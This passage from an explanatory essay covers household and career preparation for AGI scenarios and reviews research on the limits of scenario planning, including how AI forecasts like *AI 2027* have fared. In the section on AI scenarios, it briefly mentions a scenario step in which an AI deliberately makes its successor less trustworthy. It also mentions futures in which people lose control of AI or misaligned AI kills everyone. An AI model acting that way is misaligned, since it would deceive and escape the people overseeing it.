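A mortgage is risky in the social disruption scenario. A $400,000 loan over 30 years at 6 percent costs about $28,800 a year. In Citrini's story, a product manager who earned $180,000 later makes $45,000 as a driver. The loan payments would take 16 percent of the first income and 64 percent of the second. A buyer worried about this scenario could borrow less than the bank allows, or keep a year of payments in savings. Kaufman might prefer renting if the family didn't already own a home, because a house ties up money.

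### Careers and skills

Todd suggests working either as close to AI or as far from it as possible. People who build or deploy AI are well paid for now, and work that AI does badly becomes more valuable too. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd lists several signs that a skill will gain value: it is hard for AI to take over completely, as with messy decisions or complex physical work; it makes AI more useful; it produces something people want much more of, such as healthcare; or customers want a human to do it.

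Todd uses bank tellers to show how automation can first create jobs and then destroy them. Cash machines halved the staff each branch needed. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years, until people began banking on their phones. With AI, the period of job growth might last decades if AGI is delayed, years in a slow takeoff, but only months in a fast one.

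Todd doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber instead, because the difference in pay is still large. Suppose consultants earn $90,000 and plumbers $60,000. If consultants' pay fell by 3 percent a year and plumbers' pay rose by 3 percent, the two would take nearly seven years to become equal. But this comparison only holds if the student gets hired, which is less certain in the occupations most exposed to AI, so students should also check whether firms in their field are still hiring beginners.

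In 2023, Mowshowitz advised people to lean towards coding if they were unsure what to learn. That looks riskier for a beginner now that AI writes so much code, although Todd thinks engineers who can review its work are busier and more valuable than ever.

*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) recommends concentrating on work whose answers are hard to check, such as deciding what to build. It also warns against letting AI do the work people learn from. As evidence, it cites research in which doctors who routinely used AI during endoscopies did worse when they worked without it, and law students who used chatbots made more critical errors. It suggests that beginners first do a task themselves and then compare their work with the AI's.

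### Two careers under the same forecast

For people who also want to use their careers to make the AI transition go better, Todd describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd argues that not everyone should bet on the earliest date, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different influence today.

Suppose a 25-year-old graduate and a senior official both think there is a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2029. Each can start working on AI policy now or spend three years studying first. The scores below are invented and represent how much good their work would do.

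| Choice | AGI by 2029 | Later AGI or a plateau | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate starts now | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Graduate studies first | 0 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Official starts now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Official studies first | 0 | 22 | 15.4 |

The graduate should study first and the official should start now, even though they agree completely about timelines. With these scores, the graduate should change plans only if the chance of AGI by 2029 is above 75 percent, and the official should do so only if it is below about 9 percent. A graduate who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast might well put the chance above 75 percent, and should then start now.

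Real choices are less stark, because graduates learn on the job. Todd also thinks people can move into this kind of work within a few months, even without a background in AI. Still, the example shows that a long degree is partly a bet that AGI will arrive later.

Their personal risks differ as well. The graduate has few savings and perhaps 40 years of pay to lose, and so would suffer much more than the official from a collapse in wages. The official is closer to drawing a pension and has more reason to worry about a crash in share prices or a government that can't pay what it promised.

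### Where to live

Todd suggests having a safe place to live outside a city. Moving to the countryside early in the COVID pandemic made Todd's year much more pleasant. A rural home could also be safer if a war began or if AI helped someone cause a pandemic.

In the social disruption scenario, however, a village may be a bad place to look for work. Todd expects jobs based on personal contact to keep their value, and many of these are in cities. Someone who arranges to stay with relatives in the country during an emergency would get much of the safety without moving.

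Todd also recommends citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States, because its government could afford to pay people more. In the 2025 interview, Todd guessed that someone arriving on a work visa could apply after five to seven years. It often takes longer, since US law normally requires five years of permanent residence first. That is far too slow for a takeoff in 2027, but citizenship could help in a slow takeoff in the 2030s. Todd isn't doing it, because moving would be too big a personal sacrifice.

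### Emergency supplies

Food and water are worth storing for futures in which something goes badly wrong but most people survive, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a cyberattack that cuts off electricity and card payments. They are unnecessary if life goes on as usual and useless if misaligned AI kills everyone, in which case a luxury bunker probably wouldn't help either.

One writer suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations, then going back to helping prevent the disaster. Suppose someone spends £300 on supplies and sees a 5 percent chance of needing them before they expire. The purchase is worthwhile if having the supplies in an emergency would be worth at least £6,000. Many people would value two weeks of water and medicine that highly when the shops are shut. With the same 5 percent chance of being needed, a £50,000 shelter would have to be worth at least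 £1 million in an emergency.

Protection against cyberattacks is cheaper still. Levin advises people to copy irreplaceable photos and documents to an offline drive. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* recommends a password manager, a hardware security key and checking any urgent request through a second channel, for example by phoning the apparent sender.

People can also decide in advance what would prompt them to act. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Todd followed a published forecast of the chance of a nuclear attack on London instead of constantly reading the news, and planned to consider leaving the city if the estimate jumped.

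### Children, health and relationships

Writers give conflicting advice about whether and when to have children. Mowshowitz says people should have them even if the world may end, because children are valuable in themselves and give their parents hope. Levin advises against rushing, arguing that fertility medicine in the 2030s will make having a child in one's 40s about as routine as having one in one's 30s is today. Todd thinks waiting five years is tempting for people who otherwise don't mind when they have children, since they could work on urgent problems and see how AI turns out. Kaufman sees reasons for having children either earlier or later than planned.

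None of this is strong evidence, and Levin's prediction is especially risky to rely on. If AGI is delayed, or if clinical trials hold up new treatments, a couple who waited to have children may be unable to, which is much harder to correct than two years of saving too little.

The same caution applies to postponing medical treatment in the hope of a better one. Kaufman is a bit more willing than before to put up with sore wrists and other joint problems for now. Waiting is reasonable for a mild complaint but could be a serious mistake with a disease that gets worse.

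Levin's advice on staying alive is better supported. Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58 percent of the risk of death among Americans aged 15 to 44, so avoiding motorcycles, drunk driving and violent people, and looking after one's mental health, can greatly reduce that risk. Levin argues that these precautions matter more if AI is about to lengthen healthy lives, because someone who dies at 35 might lose far more than the usual 45 years. That argument is speculative, but the precautions are worth taking even if AI doesn't lengthen lives.

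Mowshowitz warns that living as if there were no future can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty, and recommends keeping up a normal life. Todd compares a possible takeoff to the first weeks of COVID without an end, and suggests exercise, time with friends and regular breaks from the news. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* adds that people can build savings in months and learn new skills in a year or two, while close relationships take much longer. Waiting for a crisis to get to know the neighbours will therefore probably be too late.

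## Where does scenario planning fail?

Most research on scenario planning measures whether scenarios make people's judgment more confident, accurate or flexible, usually within hours or days. Few studies have tested whether people who plan with scenarios get better results years later.

### Forecasts can get worse

In a 1987 experiment, Schnaars and Topol gave people a series of past figures to forecast from, along with optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident but no more accurate, according to Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*.

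In their own experiment, Goodwin and colleagues showed 68 business students artificial weekly sales figures for six phones and tablets. The figures varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. One group saw only these figures. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, which were mild for one group and extreme for the other.

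| Forecaster | Average error |
|---|---|
| Students without scenarios | 16.9 units |
| Students with mild scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Students with extreme scenarios | 23.4 units |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 units |

The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure. If sales had just been high, they paid attention to the optimistic scenario, discounted the pessimistic one and mistook a random jump for a real change. The scenarios also didn't make them more cautious. The students underestimated how much sales varied in 402 of 408 cases.

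These scenarios couldn't have improved the forecasts, because the sales were random whatever the scenarios described. The experiment shows that scenarios can distract people, but not that an informative scenario is useless. People could make the same mistake with AI. Someone who reads a fast and a slow scenario the week an impressive new model comes out may believe the fast one, then change their mind after a disappointing release.

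### Confidence, bias and flexibility

In 1993, Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. MBA students estimated figures such as a company's market share as a range, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident in their predictions about the world fifty years ahead, including the murder rate in Chicago, than students who hadn't. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that Schoemaker had no control group and that his MBA students knew more about what they were estimating.

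Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students. In three one-day workshops, transport executives, government planners and others judged real investments in American roads, railways and ports, looking 30 years ahead. They answered the same questions before seeing any scenario and again after comparing several. In the first two workshops, they also answered after studying a single scenario.

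At the second workshop, 198 of 285 judgments changed between the first and last surveys, but average confidence stayed at 81 percent. The changes tended to follow the single scenario each group had used. When experts changed their minds about an investment, 63 percent of the changes favoured it if their group considered it useful in its scenario, and 69 percent went against it if the group considered it wasteful. An official who has read only *AI 2027* may therefore come to favour whatever would help in that scenario.

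At the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four investment strategies, which ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 percent after the experts compared several scenarios. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues may explain some of the change.

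*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a controlled experiment, found a similar effect. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. Those shown scenarios more often chose a strategy that did well across the whole range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is encouraging for anyone who wants robust preparations, but it also means that the choice of worst case can strongly influence the decision.

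Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found less of this bias after scenario planning in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It also found better decisions than with traditional planning tools, but the students rated their own decisions.

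### Imagining more futures inflates probabilities

Philip Tetlock, who later proposed tying forecasts to scenarios, ran a scenario exercise with political experts around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. When the experts estimated whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100 percent, as they should. They then estimated many specific futures that combined election results, referendum results, economic slumps and levels of hostility, and these probabilities added up to 158 percent on average.

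The experts Tetlock calls foxes did worst in the scenario exercise, giving probabilities that added up to 209 percent. Foxes draw on many ideas and readily consider that they may be wrong, and they usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The exercise also raised the experts' probability estimates for events that never happened, according to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the odder possibilities.

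Scaling the probabilities back to 100 percent doesn't fully correct the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 30 percent chance of breaking up and a 70 percent chance of surviving. After the expert imagines the details, the estimates for all the ways of breaking up total 60 percent, and those for all the ways of surviving total 98 percent. Dividing both by 1.58 puts the chance of a break-up at 38 percent, though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes made this kind of adjustment and ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

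Planners can avoid the problem by assigning probabilities to the answers to a few broad questions instead of to stories. If they then split an answer into narrower ones, the probabilities of the narrower answers should add up to the probability of the original.

### Why detail persuades

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but it can make the story more believable. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* describes a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters and planners, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability.

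Forecasters gave a higher probability to an invasion and a suspension of relations between two countries than other forecasters gave to the suspension alone. This can't be right, because the suspension happens in every future where both events happen. Psychologists call this error the conjunction effect. The invasion makes the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break. Each forecaster saw only one of the statements, so none could notice the contradiction. Someone who reads a detailed AI scenario has nothing to compare it with either, unless the planner puts a plain statement beside it, such as "people lose control of AI by 2030", and asks for the probability of that first.

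Even a five-step story, with each step 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has only a 33 percent chance of coming true in full. Each step would need to be about 87 percent likely for the whole story to have a 50 percent chance.

Disaster can be likely even when each specific story about it is unlikely, because a bad outcome may have many causes. If there were five independent ways to lose control of AI, each with a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 67 percent. A planner who rejects a story as too specific to come true should check how many other stories end in the same outcome.

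Schoemaker thinks scenario planning works partly by using one bias to counter another. A vivid story seems more likely than it is, so it can make an overconfident manager take a neglected future seriously. This helps if the manager then tests a plan against that future, but does harm if the manager starts to expect it.

### Whether results improve

Phadnis and colleagues argue that the results of scenario planning are hard to test because organisations use scenarios in very different ways and seldom publish how they plan, and because the outcome of a decision depends on much besides the planning. A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may simply have more time and money for scenario planning.

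The case literature doesn't help much either. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that it is full of apparent successes, which are weak scientific evidence because they don't show when the method fails. Researchers could learn more by documenting failures.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) comes closer to testing results. It used a business game, played over several rounds, in which players had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Those who first imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had been very successful. An AI transition may also lack the game's clear rules and winning strategy.

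INSEAD Knowledge reports that stock analysts who valued companies under several scenarios made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so other differences between the analysts may explain part of the gain. Analysts can also learn from their mistakes because companies report results every few months, an opportunity that people planning for AGI don't have.

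### How AI scenarios have fared

The best-known early success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. According to *AI 2027*, the story got many things wrong but anticipated models that write out their reasoning, the use of more computing power to improve answers, sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs.

Other parts were less accurate. In the story, AI matches expert players of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival ideological territories, which has happened much less than the story suggests.

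This is a good record for a story written in 2021, but Kokotajlo co-wrote the favourable assessment. People also remember the story because it did well. If 100 people had each written such a story with a 2 percent chance of doing this well by luck, about two would have succeeded. The record is evidence that Kokotajlo understands AI, but weaker evidence that writing detailed stories is a reliable method.

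*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. Measurable progress has been slower than in the story, but AI's contribution to research has been ahead of the story's schedule. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. The authors first estimated that progress was running at 65 percent of the story's pace, which would move the arrival to around March 2028. Their later estimate of 75 percent would move it to late 2027. An error of a year matters far more to a government that could be ready in six months than to one that needs five years to prepare.

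The gradings also can't test the most important step in the story, in which an AI deliberately makes its successor less trustworthy. Accurate predictions about spending or test scores in 2025 provide almost no evidence about whether that will happen.

### When events leave the range

A set of scenarios can also fail because events fall outside the range it covers. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science defined the lowest level of AI capability it considered plausible for 2030. At that level, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In September, OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In October, Anthropic reported that an internal model had found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. The model found the core without human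 input.

Part of the floor for 2030 was therefore out of date within four months, at least in mathematics and computer science. The rest of the description may last longer, including that AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks and isn't fully reliable. Breakthrough insights belong to the top level of the same scale, so AI had reached part of that level in one field while possibly still having weaknesses from the bottom one. A single capability score can't represent this well.

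When the officials replaced their 2023 scenarios, they kept broadly the same critical uncertainties but changed many of the scores. For example, the safety score in the scenario that became Take-Off fell from 4 to 1. The list of uncertainties seems to go out of date more slowly than the scores, so planners could keep the list for several years but check the ends of each range every few months, and immediately after any event that falls outside a range.

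### Scenarios that change the future

People may act on a scenario and so make it more or less likely. The Citrini memo may have moved share prices within a day. A story about an AI race could persuade each government that the other is about to speed up.

A successful warning can also look like a bad prediction. If real companies improve their security because *AI 2027* describes the theft of OpenBrain's model, and no theft occurs, a later grader will count the prediction as a mistake. It would be hard to tell whether the warning prevented a theft or none was ever going to happen.

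One reply is that scenarios are supposed to change decisions, so a warning that prevents a disaster is more useful than an accurate description of one. Writers can also reduce the risk of encouraging a race by showing which decisions would avoid it, and governments can keep some exercises private. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding errors, so it suits a plan for responding to an attack better than a general account of where AI is going.

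Preparing for a scenario can make it more likely, and this problem is much more serious for powerful institutions than for individuals. A person who stores food for a fast takeoff doesn't make one more likely, but a superpower that visibly prepares for an AI race might make that race more likely.

### The same few experts

Groups may publish similar scenarios because they independently reached the same conclusion or because they have been talking to each other. The acknowledgements and sources of recent work show many connections among these groups.

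| Work | People consulted | Data and earlier work used |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues | Feedback from Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan and others | Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers |
| Centre for Future Generations | Informal contact with the makers of *AI 2027*; regular meetings with other groups that write AI scenarios | Epoch AI's work on trends; Kokotajlo's 2021 story |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | The AI Security Institute, other officials, academics and industry | METR's task lengths; Epoch AI's data; the OECD's scenarios |

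Kokotajlo influenced the Centre's scenarios, commented on RAND's review and led the work on *AI 2027*. METR and Epoch AI supply much of the evidence that everyone else interprets. If METR's tests exaggerated what AI can do in ordinary work, several sets of scenarios could be wrong in the same way.

Scenarios may also become more alike if many groups draft them with the same few language models. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review by Sarma and colleagues, who directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The companies that make these models also have an interest in how people imagine the future of AI.

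In defence of these groups, few people know the subject well, and ignoring those who do would be worse. The people in the network don't all agree. Sarma and colleagues consulted both Kokotajlo, who expects AI to transform the world very soon, and Narayanan, who expects the effects to take decades. The British officials also drew on a much larger group of experts for their 2023 set of scenarios.

People in the same field can disagree and still share blind spots. Sarma and colleagues want participants to include cognitive scientists, historians of technology, complex systems researchers and economists who specialise in statistics. They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A planner could ask one group to draft scenarios without reading any existing ones, then check which futures appear in both the new and existing scenarios.

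Institutions can pay for this kind of independence. An individual who follows AI through one forum or a few podcasts usually can't, and may mistake the repetition of one view for agreement among independent sources. The cheapest remedy is to read the best critic of whichever scenario seems most convincing.

### Missing futures

Every usable set of scenarios leaves out most of what could happen. The four compared here, for example, omit a slow takeoff in which people gradually lose control of AI.

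The Centre for Future Generations published a list of factors it considered but left out of its core parameters, which makes some of the gaps easy to find. One was a future in which at least half of Americans believe AI systems are conscious. The team thought this would mainly affect the chance and details of an international safety agreement. But it could also change whether voters let companies delete models, or whether families accept a relative's relationship with one. The team also left out a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan because it saw them mainly as causes of changes it already tracked.

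The British officials list gaps in their own scenarios. They generally assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but admit that law, habit or limited access could prevent this. A government that used only these scenarios might therefore pay too little attention to the possibility of very capable AI that few people use. The officials also give little space to loneliness, inequality or the quality of jobs.

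A set of scenarios that covered every possibility would be too large to use. It is more practical to keep the set small and test the chosen plan against a few shocks outside all the scenarios, as the officials suggest. The study of Shell in Russia also suggests that practice with one set of futures can help managers respond to changes outside it.

Leaving out possible futures is a bigger problem for individuals than for governments. Governments and think tanks write scenarios about countries, so a nurse with a sick parent and a mortgage won't find what matters most to their family. A government can also spread its money over many projects and survive a few failures, while a person may have planned a whole career around one future.

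### Plans that nobody uses

Even a good set of scenarios is useless if nobody acts on it. According to Sarma and colleagues, decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, and Wack's experience at Shell suggests that managers may ignore scenarios too.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and attributes such failures to strategic inertia. Managers under pressure may defend a strategy that isn't working, put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. The paper also reports that interviews before the exercise can help show whether an organisation is ready for it. If every manager says the real decision belongs to another department, a consultant should probably settle who will decide before writing any scenarios.

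The experiments suggest that scenarios have the least effect on the people who are surest of themselves. At the port workshop, experts changed 71 percent of their judgments after studying one scenario, but only 37 percent of the judgments they had been certain about. The most successful players in the business game gained the least from the exercise. This is worrying for AI, because the leading companies have succeeded for years with roughly one strategy, building larger models with more computing power. They may be the hardest to persuade that this strategy could stop working or become too dangerous.

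An organisation can improve its chances of acting on its scenarios by ending each exercise with a named person, a budget and a date. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to test policies, but that alone doesn't show that any policy changed.

Individuals have less trouble acting on their plans. Someone who decides to build up three months of savings can start the same evening, whereas a ministry needs money from the treasury and the agreement of several departments. Individuals do procrastinate, but no colleague can veto their plans.

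### When everyone takes the same advice

A way of preparing can be sensible for one person but harmful if everybody adopts it. Suppose a town has 100 plumbers and enough work for 120. An accountant who retrains as a plumber will probably find work. If 60 accountants read the same article about jobs that AI can't do and all retrain as plumbers, the town will have 40 more plumbers than it needs.

Saving has a similar problem, since households that all cut their spending at once can help cause the layoffs they fear. Public unemployment insurance can reduce this danger, because people who trust it don't need to save as much. Timing also matters, because buying two weeks of food in a quiet month gives shops time to restock, while buying it during a panic helps empty the shelves.

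For companies and countries, the harm can be much larger. A company that shortens its safety tests to keep up with a competitor gives the competitor a reason to do the same. Two governments can start an AI race if each assumes the other will race.

Many preparations don't have this defect. If every hospital keeps working backups, criminals have less reason to attack hospitals. Published alignment research can help every developer. Planners can also test each preparation by asking what would happen if everyone else made it too.

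Individuals can run this test but can do little about a bad result, since one accountant can't stop the other 59 from retraining. Institutions have more responsibility because they have more options. A government can publish how many plumbers are already in training, companies can support testing rules that also bind their competitors, and rival countries can negotiate limits that neither would accept alone.
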